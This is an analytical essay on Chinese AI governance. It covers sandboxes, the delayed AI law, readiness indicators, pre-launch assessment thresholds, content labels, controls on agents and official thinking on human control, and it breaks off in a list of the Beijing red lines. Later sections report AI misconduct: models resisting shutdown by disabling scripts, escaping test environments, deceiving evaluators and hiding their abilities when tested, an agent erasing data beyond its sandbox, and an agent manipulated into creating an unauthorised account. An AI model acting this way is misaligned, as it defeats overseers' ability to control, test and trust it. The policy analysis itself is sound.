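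TC260 calls this leeway *rongcuo jiucuo* (容错纠错), which means tolerating and correcting errors. Luo and Hong, in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, treat the sandbox as a way to balance risk regulation with incentives to innovate. They also note that Chinese research on sandboxes has mostly been about financial technology. A bank can often correct an error by calculating its customers' losses and refunding them, but the harm from leaking a patient's medical history is harder to measure and compensate.

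The leeway is also narrower than it looks. TC260's instruction to act against threats to people's lawful rights could apply to almost any error that harms a customer, including the misdirected records. Because the framework is only guidance, TC260 cannot use it to exempt a company from legal duties. An authority with legal power would have to grant the exemption. Xu's proposal includes protection for people's rights and exemption from liability, and a health care sandbox would need both.

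A regulatory sandbox exempts companies from liability, which helps them only if they would otherwise be liable. The sandbox therefore depends on binding law, even though its supporters present it as an alternative to legislating too soon.

### What became of the comprehensive AI law

After announcing a draft AI law in 2023, the State Council listed it again in its legislative plan for 2024. In its 2025 plan it mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

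Scholars meanwhile wrote their own draft AI laws, two of which Wang and colleagues compare. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law would set up a centralised, precautionary system in which regulators could restrict risky AI before it caused harm. The other draft, titled the Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China, would sort AI into tiers, regulate each according to its risk and leave more room for innovation. Neither has legal force. The choice is partly between making developers wait while regulators assess uncertain risks and exposing the public to some products that regulators do not yet understand.

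Wang and colleagues favour passing legislation in phases, and by late 2024 China was already doing something similar. Legislators were adding AI provisions to other laws, such as a proposal on academic degrees that dealt with students who have AI write their dissertations. CAC required providers of certain algorithms to register them before offering a service, and its registry held 2,579 entries by August 2024. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which includes an article on AI, followed in January 2026.

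China has still not passed its comprehensive AI law. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 survey contrasts the European Union's comprehensive AI legislation with China's "targeted rules". That same month, the National Development and Reform Commission was still promising to speed up work on the law.

Supporters of agile governance could call this patience, but three years of preparation without a statute might equally be a sign of disagreement over what to put in it. Either way, the delay means that CAC's rules must still rest on older statutes about cybersecurity and data. Those statutes cover a chatbot that leaks data well enough, but they are a less obvious basis for ordering a laboratory to stop training a dangerous model that it has never released.

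### How ready 24 countries are

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* also contains the most detailed recent attempt to measure how well countries have prepared. Zeng Yi led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Zeng's institute, Renmin University, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself. The many outside contributors included Xue Lan, the British Standards Institution, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. The group presents the findings as scholarly judgements, not as any country's position.

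The group assessed 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries (including China) and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They recorded laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions since January 2024.

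They then combined these answers into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each one, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The tier depends on which facts are true of a country, not just how many. On the indicator for AI law, a country with only a national strategy and an ethics code gets a C. One dedicated AI rule raises it to a B. An A also requires a regulator to have at least opened an investigation or called a meeting about a specific AI product. Ministry rules count as AI law here, so China's lack of a comprehensive statute does not necessarily lower its tier.

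The researchers regard S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". They calculated no overall scores or rankings for countries.

| Area | Assessments in tier S or A | Weakest indicator, with countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7 of 24) |
| Risk monitoring and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
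| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source AI (5) |

These figures support the claim that testing lags behind law. Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, but fewer than 40% had stable arrangements under the indicator that covers red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

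Still, the percentages do not all measure the same thing. A country can get an A for AI law if it has one rule and its regulator has opened one investigation. It can get an A for control over deployment only if its regulator has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country whose companies had given no cause for that would score lower, however well it had prepared. Some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably comes from differences in how hard it is to earn an A.

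High-income countries were clearly more ready, as Zeng had said in July, about six weeks before the cut-off date. The other two groups were about equally ready, but one of them had only three countries, including India, so that comparison doesn't mean much. The researchers also answered "no" whenever they found no public evidence, which counts against governments that publish little.

The assessment does not show whether law is falling further behind AI capability, because it covers a single date and does not measure the pace of the technology. The World Internet Conference plans to publish a report every year, so later editions could at least show whether governments are becoming better prepared.

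### Guidance as a yardstick

One objection is that guidance without enforcement does not close the gap between policy and technology. A company rushing to release a product can ignore the Safety Framework, and the companies most likely to do so are those whose products most need checking.

Wen Yuheng's answer to this concern was that a sensible company will measure itself against the guidance before a regulator does. He added that a company that follows the guidance voluntarily will win more trust from its users.

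The framework is a good answer to the concern that policy lags behind technology where regulators already have a reason to inspect. The provider of a public chatbot has to register it and in many cases pass an assessment, and officials can apply the framework when they review it. A laboratory with an unreleased model may never face such an inspection. Even for public products, regulators can only measure what they know how to test, and there is still no regular testing for hidden flaws.

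The point about trust is weaker, since users cannot see whether a company has followed the guidance or only claims to have. Li Yangchun described a system in which third parties verify a company's self-assessment and regulators then make spot checks, which would give users some reason to believe a claim that passed both.

A better defence of starting with guidance is that some of it becomes law. In May 2026 CAC, the industry ministry and the state planner issued a policy on AI agents. By September, Outlook India reported, China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the world's first. This is how agile governance is supposed to work, with officials issuing guidance first and making it binding once they know more. But the standard is still only a draft, and Chinese drafts can take a long time to become law, as the comprehensive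 AI law shows. Until the standard takes effect, a company that gives an agent too much freedom goes against TC260's advice but breaks the law only if an existing rule covers the case.

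## What "traceable" and "reviewable" AI means

In Chinese policy documents, "traceable" (*ke zhuisu*, 可追溯) means that there is a record of what an AI system did, and "reviewable" (*ke shenhe*, 可审核) means that officials have the right to examine it. Officials need both when they suspect that an agent has exceeded its permissions or that a chatbot breaks the content rules. The two words often appear together in a short list of adjectives that has changed little since 2019.

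### The wording since 2019

In its Governance Principles of June 2019, an expert committee linked to the science ministry wrote that AI systems should gradually become reviewable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖). The committee added "verifiable" and "predictable" in its Ethical Norms of September 2021. It also described humans as ultimately responsible for AI, so a trace should end at a person or an organisation, however much software lies in between.

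The Foreign Ministry introduced the formula into diplomacy in 2023 with the Governance Initiative. In the official English version, developers should build "trustworthy AI technologies that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". The Chinese version uses the same four adjectives as in 2019 but omits "gradually".

The translation changes the meaning in small ways. "Trustworthy" comes last in the Chinese list but first in the English, which makes the other three qualities sound like the reasons for trust. But a reviewer might examine a system and conclude that it shouldn't be trusted. "Monitored" is also a loose translation of *jiandu* (监督), which usually means supervision by someone with authority. Chinese has another word, *jiance* (监测), for technical monitoring.

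*Shenhe* is the hardest of the four to translate. It means examining something and deciding whether it passes, and Chinese platforms use it for content moderation. Some translators write "auditable", which suggests an independent auditor, but the usual Chinese word for an audit is *shenji* (审计). TC260 uses *shenji* in Safety Framework 3.0 when it complains that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models. A government that promises reviewable AI could therefore keep its promise by having its own regulator check systems before launch, without any independent audit.

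Point 10 of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) proposes to "explore traceability management systems for AI services" in order to prevent misuse and abuse. This is narrower than the 2023 sentence, which was about the technology that developers build, since misuse is mostly by users. TC260 had already recommended such a traceability system in version 1.0 of the Safety Framework, where it meant digital certificates for public AI systems and labels on what they produce. The plan probably means much the same. It addresses explaining a model's behaviour in a separate sentence, on interpretability and transparency, and calls for a system of risk testing without naming who should do the tests.

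### Three things to trace and three possible reviewers

"Traceable" can refer to content, causes or responsibility. It can mean that people can find out where a text, image or video came from, why a system gave a certain answer or took a certain action, or who is responsible for the result.

Investigators may be able to establish who is responsible for an AI failure without finding its technical cause, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital's AI system tells a nurse to send home a patient who is having a heart attack. The logs might show which version of the model was running, what symptoms the nurse entered and that nobody checked the advice. That could be enough to hold the hospital responsible, even if no engineer can explain why the model misjudged the symptoms. In another case, engineers might trace a fault to a poisoned dataset but never learn who poisoned it.

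Causes are the hardest to trace because deep learning is opaque. TC260 says this opacity hinders *suyuan zhuize* (溯源追责), a term that combines tracing a source with pursuing whoever is responsible. That combination may explain why Chinese officials can talk confidently about traceable AI while admitting that they cannot explain the models, since they can often find a responsible company without understanding the cause.

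The reviewer might be the company itself, a third party or the regulator. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies wants all three to do reviews. The company knows its system best but has the strongest reason to approve it. A third party has less to gain from a good result, unless the company is paying for the test. But it can usually see only what the company shows it. Only the regulator can demand documents and punish a refusal.

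Third parties already do some of this work. CAICT evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). CAICT has no power to withdraw a model, so any consequence would have to come from a ministry or the developer.

### Filing and assessment before launch

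The state's review usually begins with filing. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms with CAC within ten working days of offering a service that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly one that could influence what many people think or help them organise. The company describes the algorithm and its use and submits a self-assessment. CAC then publishes a summary and issues a number, which the company must display. Filing links the algorithm to a named company but explains little about why the algorithm makes a particular decision.

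CAC extended this approach in the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. According to Zhang and colleagues, the provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. The measures also make the provider legally responsible as the producer of the content, so a chatbot company cannot simply blame its model for an illegal answer.

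Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China is the main trigger for the measures, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. A company that only tests a model internally is not covered. Once it offers a public service, regulators can look back at how the model was made and ask about the sources and scale of the training data, the rules human annotators followed and how the algorithm works.

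The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, published in April 2025, sets out how providers can carry out the assessment. Zhang and colleagues count 31 categories of risk in it, including illegal content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and unreliable service. The standard was developed from a February 2024 TC260 technical document that had already set numerical pass marks. These are the main figures from the 2024 document.

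| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with keywords or a classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

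The requirement in the last row prevents a cautious company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese history or the political system. TC260 included these subjects among the questions a model should answer, and a chatbot that refused more than 15 of the 300 would fail.

The other pass marks are lenient. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions and still pass. This may be reasonable for rude or biased answers, which each do limited damage. But a percentage is a poor test for rare and terrible harms, because one answer containing a workable recipe for a biological weapon would lower the model's score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Even so, Zhang and colleagues think the numerical thresholds could be a template for stricter tests.

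### Visible and hidden labels

The filing system identifies the company behind a service. Investigators depend on labels to trace a particular picture or video. These labels became compulsory on 1 September 2025 under measures from CAC and three other agencies, and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets their format.

A visible label is text, sound or a symbol that people can notice. A realistic AI-generated video, for example, must show one on its opening frame and near the player. A hidden label is stored in the file's metadata, which is information saved alongside the content. It states that AI made or altered the content and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the file. It does not have to include the user's name.

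Platforms have to check for these labels when someone uploads a file. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader says they used AI, the platform marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader doesn't say so either but the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. The platform also adds its own name and reference number to the metadata, so that investigators can follow the file as it spreads.

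### Following a fake video to its maker

Suppose someone uses a Chinese video service to fake a clip in which a bank's chairman announces that withdrawals will stop on Friday. The clip spreads on social media and customers start queuing outside branches. If everyone has followed the rules, investigators can proceed as follows:

1. They read the hidden label, which gives them the video service's code and the file's reference number.
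2. They take the number to the video service, whose logs should connect it to an account and a time.
3. They look up the account holder. Providers of services that create or alter media must verify their users' real identities, often through a mobile phone number.
4. They establish who was using the account, because the holder might have lent it to someone or lost control of it.

The maker can easily break this trail. Recording the screen creates a new file without the original metadata, including the reference number, and cropping the picture may remove the visible label. The measures ban malicious removal of labels and supplying tools for it, but the ban does not restore a lost reference number. A digital watermark in the picture itself might survive the recording, but CAC only encourages providers to use watermarks and does not require them.

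A user can also lawfully ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the video, and it must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The copy should still carry the hidden label. But if the user removes that label and the video appears eight months later, the provider may no longer have a record of who requested it.

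Content is hardest to trace when its maker downloads an open model and runs it on a private computer. Anyone who can edit the software can switch off the labels, and no provider holds an account or a log. The developer may have no duty to help, since Zhao pointed out that releasing a model's weights might not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar, noted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 calls for stronger safety management of open-source AI, but such guidance will do little to stop someone forging content at home.

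Investigators would then have to start with the person who uploaded the clip. If that person had received it in a chat group, investigators would have to find out who posted it there, and so on back to the maker. The AI rules would be almost no help at this stage, because the police would be tracing messages and accounts, as they would with any rumour.

### Identity, permissions, approval and retirement for agents

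AI agents need more than content labels because they can send emails, spend money and delete files. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal guide on Mondaq, treats the May 2026 policy on agents as a sign of how regulation will develop. Wang Lingyi (2026) reported in *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统*, an essay on the business site Huxiu, that the policy proposes a registration platform, digital identities and permission controls. The policy also bars agents from going beyond what their users have authorised.

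Appendix 2 of TC260's Safety Framework 3.0 sets out a separate risk management framework for agents. According to Wang's summary, version 3.0 covers an agent's design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and deactivation. An investigator therefore needs records from each of these stages, starting with the agent's identity.

Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, argues that other people and systems must be able to recognise, verify and trace an agent's identity. He added that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, which falls on the people, organisations and platforms behind it, according to China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026). The China Internet Network Information Center, which manages China's national domain names, launched an identity platform in September 2026. According to Wang, the platform uses domain names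 and digital certificates to confirm agents' identities. It does not decide whether an agent may make a payment.

An agent's identity can mislead if the records behind it are poor. In the Mondaq guide's example, an administrator's agent keeps a login credential in its memory, and an ordinary user persuades it to create an unauthorised account. If the log records only that the administrator's agent created the account, the administrator looks guilty instead of the user. A company that cannot prove who authorised an action may also do badly in court.

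Permissions should limit what an agent can do even when it misunderstands its instructions. At the computing conference where Yu spoke, Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described a student who asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and erased all the data, China Youth Daily reported. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer at Ant Group, said that ambiguous human language makes it hard to define an agent's limits precisely. This is a good reason to enforce the limits in separate software, which can block a command however the model interprets the user's instructions.

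Wang proposes that when one agent passes work to another, the second agent's permissions must be a subset of the first's. If a user authorises a travel agent to spend 5,000 yuan on a flight, the payment agent it calls may not spend 6,000 yuan or use the money for a hotel. Investigators would need a record of each handover to check whether the agents followed this rule.

For dangerous actions, a person may also have to approve each step. *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点* (2026), another legal guide on Mondaq, advises companies to block such actions by default, send them to a qualified person and record the decision. Writing "ask first" in the agent's instructions is not enough because the agent may forget the instruction or an attacker may override it. The guide would let agents search public information freely but would require two approvals for payments. It warns against requiring approval for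 everything, since tired employees will start approving requests without reading them. It also says that agents should not delete logs or raise their own permissions. An agent that could do either might destroy evidence or leave a misleading record of what its owner had allowed.

Companies can easily neglect the steps needed to retire an AI agent. If a company stops using an agent but leaves its credentials active, an attacker could use them to act under the agent's name. The company should cancel the credentials but keep enough records to investigate the agent's past mistakes. Keeping these records can conflict with privacy, because the agent's memory may contain a lot of customers' personal information that the company ought to delete.

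Most of this detail is still advice. The legal guides have no official force, and the two TC260 guides that Zhao mentions, one on deploying agents and a draft on developing them, are not mandatory standards. Duties are becoming somewhat firmer, though. In March 2026 ten government departments issued trial measures on AI ethics reviews, and the approval guide lists traceable responsibility among the points reviewers should examine. Even so, Wang considers assigning responsibility the least mature part of China's system for agents.

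### What officials say compliance testing lacks

Wang Zhiwei, the division head at CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that the tests have two main gaps. The first is the lack of regular testing for hidden flaws, described earlier. The second concerns risks that span AI, data security and personal information, for which he said both compliance requirements and technical tools needed strengthening.

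The second gap might arise with an agent that leaks medical records. One team may have tested the model's answers and another checked how the company stores personal data, and the agent could have passed both checks. Neither team would necessarily have tested whether a malicious email could get the agent to send the records to a stranger. CAICT described a similar problem in January 2026, when it wrote that traditional management methods were hard to adapt to AI.

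These admissions weaken the claim that AI services in China are already reviewable, even though regulators can demand to see a company's training data.

### Regulators and embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed a different kind of review, in which independent evaluators would work inside AI laboratories while a model is still in training. The evaluators would have the same access as employees, and checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. American regulation does not require this. Zhao compared the proposal with China's rules in his interview with The Indian Express.

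China's regulators can stop a company from offering a public service, a power that such evaluators might lack. They can also scrutinise how a model was trained. But a company's duty to disclose this depends on the service, and an inspection before launch comes after most of the training has finished. TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training. As Zhao explained, this is only guidance, and it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to continuing access.

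The timing matters most if a model can deceive its testers, as in some of the incidents TC260 describes. A regulator who tests such a model once, shortly before launch, may see only its good behaviour. An evaluator who had followed the training for months could compare earlier versions and notice a suspicious change. This would give the evaluator more evidence, though it would not guarantee detection.

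It is harder to identify a suitable evaluator in China. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have technical experience, and neither needs to sell a company's chatbot. But both are linked to the government, so their evaluators could be independent of the company but not of the state. That might be acceptable when testing for dangerous capabilities, because the government also wants accurate results. It would be less reassuring if the evaluators found a fault in a model that the government was using or was eager to release.

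Amodei's proposal also has political problems because he combined it with measures to preserve America's lead, including blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to consider both the safety benefits and the competitive disadvantages. Chinese officials could adopt continuous evaluation without accepting the rest of his plan, but so far they have not created a right to such evaluation.

### Accountability or surveillance

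Police could use these records to identify a satirist as easily as a fraudster. Chinese users' accounts are tied to their real identities, and providers must act against illegal content. The first group of risks in the standard's 2024 predecessor is content that violates core socialist values, such as attacks on the political system. Zhang and colleagues also describe emergency guidelines from TC260 that recommend automated, real-time monitoring of what users type and what models answer. This monitoring could detect people asking about banned subjects as well as people planning cyberattacks.

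This can change behaviour even if the police never look at the logs. A person who has linked a chatbot account to a phone number might avoid asking a political question or an embarrassing medical one. The effect would be hard to measure, since nobody records the questions people decide not to ask.

The argument for traceability is also strong. If a fake voice persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings, she needs the police to find the person behind it. If an agent deletes a company's accounts, the company needs to know whether an employee, a supplier or an attacker was responsible. Records can help individuals against powerful organisations too. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them. A bank would struggle to explain why it refused a loan if it had no record of how the decision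 was made.

Both arguments have merit, but they justify keeping different records. To hold a company accountable, an investigator mainly needs the model's version, the permissions, the tool calls and the names of the employees who approved them, and rarely needs the identity of every customer who has asked the chatbot a question. Identity records are most useful against fraud and other crimes by users, but they also make political surveillance easy. A government could require detailed system logs while limiting how long companies keep users' identities and who may see them.

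China has some limits of this kind. The 2021 Data Security Law requires the police to go through strict approval procedures before obtaining data, but it does not require a judge's approval, so users have to rely largely on the state to restrain itself.

The obligation to be traceable also falls more heavily on companies and users than on the state. In the 2025 plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did call for regular safety assessments of AI in public services. Wang describes Shanghai's trial rules for an agent that helps supervise government purchasing. The rules keep human review and do not let the agent make official decisions. These are sensible precautions, but the 2025 plan does not propose letting citizens see the assessments.

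## Keeping AI under human control

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that governments must ensure AI always stays under human control, am730 (2026) reported. Chinese officials and their advisers have used almost the same phrase (始终处于人类控制之下) since 2021. The phrase can mean at least four things, and speakers rarely say which they mean.

### Four kinds of control

The most modest form of human control is to let users make the final decision. Under the May 2026 policy on agents, users should be able to do this and should also know which decisions an agent has made on its own, according to Outlook India. For example, if an agent picks a flight, the user can still refuse to buy the ticket.

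People may also need to interrupt a system while it is running. The science ministry's expert committee made "controllable and trustworthy" one of six basic requirements in its Ethical Norms of September 2021, and wrote that people have the right to halt an AI system at any time. A user's final say has little effect if the agent has disabled its off switch. But even if an engineer can halt a trading program instantly, it may already have made thousands of trades that nobody approved.

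"Controllable" (可控) can also refer to the state's control over a technology. For years, senior leaders called for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged from the context that they were thinking about national security and sovereign control, not the technical safety of the systems. A power company that relies on a foreign model lacks this kind of control, even if the model follows every instruction, because a foreign government could order the supplier to withdraw it.

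In military texts, human control means that people decide when a weapon may use force. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These kinds of control can conflict. When a regulator orders a chatbot company to block a topic, the state gains control over the technology and users lose some of theirs. A ministry might have full legal power over a laboratory whose engineers cannot stop their own model. A promise of "human control" doesn't mean much until its author explains which humans will have it and what they will be able to do.

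### How loss of control entered official texts

Chinese scientists wrote about the danger before officials did. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, described a "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain and improve itself. He was hopeful about it but admitted that he did not know whether people would meet angels or devils, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

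In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. One co-author was Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. The paper attributes the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram found the paper muddled, partly because it treats consciousness as something to develop in one passage and as a means of escaping control in another. But the Carnegie Endowment regards Gao's paper and later lectures as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks.

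The Carnegie Endowment identified the Ethical Norms as the first hint of these concerns in Chinese policy. The hint was faint, since the right to stop an AI system is also useful for everyday consumer products such as shopping apps. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies read the norms as a message to technology giants that had built their businesses on recommendation algorithms, the Russian site TJ reported.

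The Foreign Ministry included human control in the Governance Initiative of October 2023. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. TC260 was more explicit in September 2024, when it wrote in version 1.0 of the Safety Framework that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. According to Outlook India, TC260 added in version 2.0 that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first.

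China's top leaders spoke in more general terms. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven most senior officials, warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, said in Shanghai that July that AI could escape control if it repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The official summary of the Politburo session mentioned only "unprecedented risks and challenges", so it is unclear whether he gave the leaders the same warning.

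Xi's July 2026 speech contained his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Two months later, TC260 included part of the speech in version 3.0, whose fifth principle repeats almost word for word his call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. But TC260 had already made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025. The idea seems to have passed from the experts to Xi, whose wording TC260 then adopted.

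DigiChina also doubted that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean by alignment risk, in which a model pursues goals its developers never intended. His distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is the best evidence that he did, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. That evidence is weak, though, because TC260 applies "inherent" to foreign export controls as well as to models that disobey.

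### Deception, self-improvement and catastrophe in version 3.0

In version 1.0, TC260 described AI escaping control as a future possibility. By version 3.0, it could cite reported cases of models showing some of this behaviour. In item 2.1.1(d), on behaviour that departs from expectations, TC260 writes that a model trying to complete a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation. It may also get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

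A box beside the item, based on industry reports, describes the incidents covered earlier, such as models disabling shutdown scripts and escaping from test environments. Some models hid their abilities after detecting that they were being tested. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations less reliable. Unreliable evaluations may be the most serious problem for a regulator, because a model that hides a dangerous ability during a test will pass it.

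TC260's warning about self-improving AI concerns models that each help produce a better one. People could lose control of this process even if no model deceived anyone. For example, if engineers need three months to check a model but it helps produce a successor in one month, their checks will fall behind. In the preface, TC260 asks for "attention and vigilance", which is advice to watch the process rather than limit it.

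TC260 is similarly cautious about catastrophic risks from AI, proposing to "actively study" (积极研究) common norms for responding to them. The sentence does not define a catastrophic risk or set a threshold at which developers should stop, and studying norms falls well short of agreeing on them. Still, it is unusual for a national cybersecurity committee to propose such norms.

In Appendix 2, TC260 makes human control of agents more practical by calling for human approval of high-risk operations. OhmyNews compared this to personnel management, with steps for hiring, delegation, approval and retirement. But approval works only if the approver knows what the agent is about to do, and the description often comes from the agent itself. A model that can mislead its evaluators might also mislead the employee who approves its requests.

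Appendix 3 contains TC260's basic principles for trustworthy AI, which date from version 2.0. According to OhmyNews, they include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These two principles make more sense as conditions for trusting the country that supplies the AI than for trusting the AI itself, because testing a model cannot show whether a government pressed its neighbour to choose between Chinese and American suppliers. By including them, TC260 makes the state's control over technology part of its definition of trustworthiness, although a model could satisfy both principles and still resist shutdown.

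### The response to American warnings

TC260 released version 3.0 while American AI leaders were arguing about whether to slow down. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, PTI reported. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress.

Chinese state media first attacked the people giving the warnings. *Global Times* accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook", and *China Daily* called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 14 September Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

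The next day, in the reply described earlier, Guo took a milder tone and said that governments should strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

The two statements are compatible. Guo accepted that AI could get out of control, but he didn't accept that the Americans should decide what to do about it. Since Amodei's plan also included measures to hold China back, a Chinese official could reject it while sharing his fear. *China Daily* was right that a safety framework without China would not be truly global. But the attacks on American motives don't settle whether development should slow down, because a company might recommend a pause because it is ahead and still be right that the next model is dangerous.

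*Global Times* even argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. The argument has some merit, since developers who never talk to each other may repeat the same dangerous mistakes. However, sharing advanced technology also gives more developers the means to make such mistakes.

### Where the scientists disagree

Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi are among the Chinese scientists most worried about human extinction. Yao co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warns that unchecked AI could marginalise humanity or drive it extinct. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and wanted governments to be ready to halt development if a model showed worrying abilities. Zeng told the UN Security Council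 in July 2023 that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks people have already lost control of AI. In 2022 he told a conference in Wuzhen that researchers had expected this to happen only when robots approached human intelligence, but it had happened while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, not that machines had seized power. At the time he dismissed the danger of people using AI to make weapons and worried more about biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems, as Logogram pointed out.

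Zhang sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. If he is right, developers cannot expect to remove the control problem by improving their models, since improving them means giving up some control. He proposes thorough evaluation and supervision throughout a system's life to prevent accidents, and legal penalties for people who deliberately misuse AI.

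Huang Tiejun expects AGI in about 2045. He signed the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months. Two years later he said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He did not withdraw his support for the pause, but pausing development is hard to combine with relying on stronger defences. Those defences work only if they keep up as others develop more powerful AI, and Huang doubts that people will invest as much in managing risks as in development. Logogram noted that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has not produced much safety research.

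Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes the "AI-45° Law", under which AI capability and safety should advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Researchers can count the coding problems that a model solves, but they have no similar unit of safety, so nobody could tell from the graph whether a laboratory had strayed from the line.

Zhou and his colleagues also arranged safety methods in three layers. Training first makes a model roughly follow human values, then engineers gain the means to examine and correct it, and finally the model reflects on its own conduct. Logogram objected that the scheme lists research goals, such as understanding a model's inner workings, as finished techniques. Even with the reflective layer, engineers would still need a way to check a model from outside, because one that deceives its evaluators could also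 produce convincing reflections on its own good behaviour.

Experts also differ on how much priority loss of control deserves. A state-affiliated think tank ranked it medium to low, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In a report for the World Internet Conference, experts wanted governments to agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and proposed an international emergency procedure for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), because the regulator has close ties to the conference.

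Some of the disagreement is only about words. Zhang's claim that people already fail to control biased algorithms is compatible with Zeng's claim that a future superintelligence might kill everyone. But they would spend a research budget differently, because Zhang's problem requires more reliable models now, while Zeng's requires a way to control systems that do not exist yet.

### The Beijing red lines

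Yao helped to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in Britain in October 2023, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reported a consensus between the two sides. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross:

1. **Replication or improvement.** It should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
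2. **Seeking power.** It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
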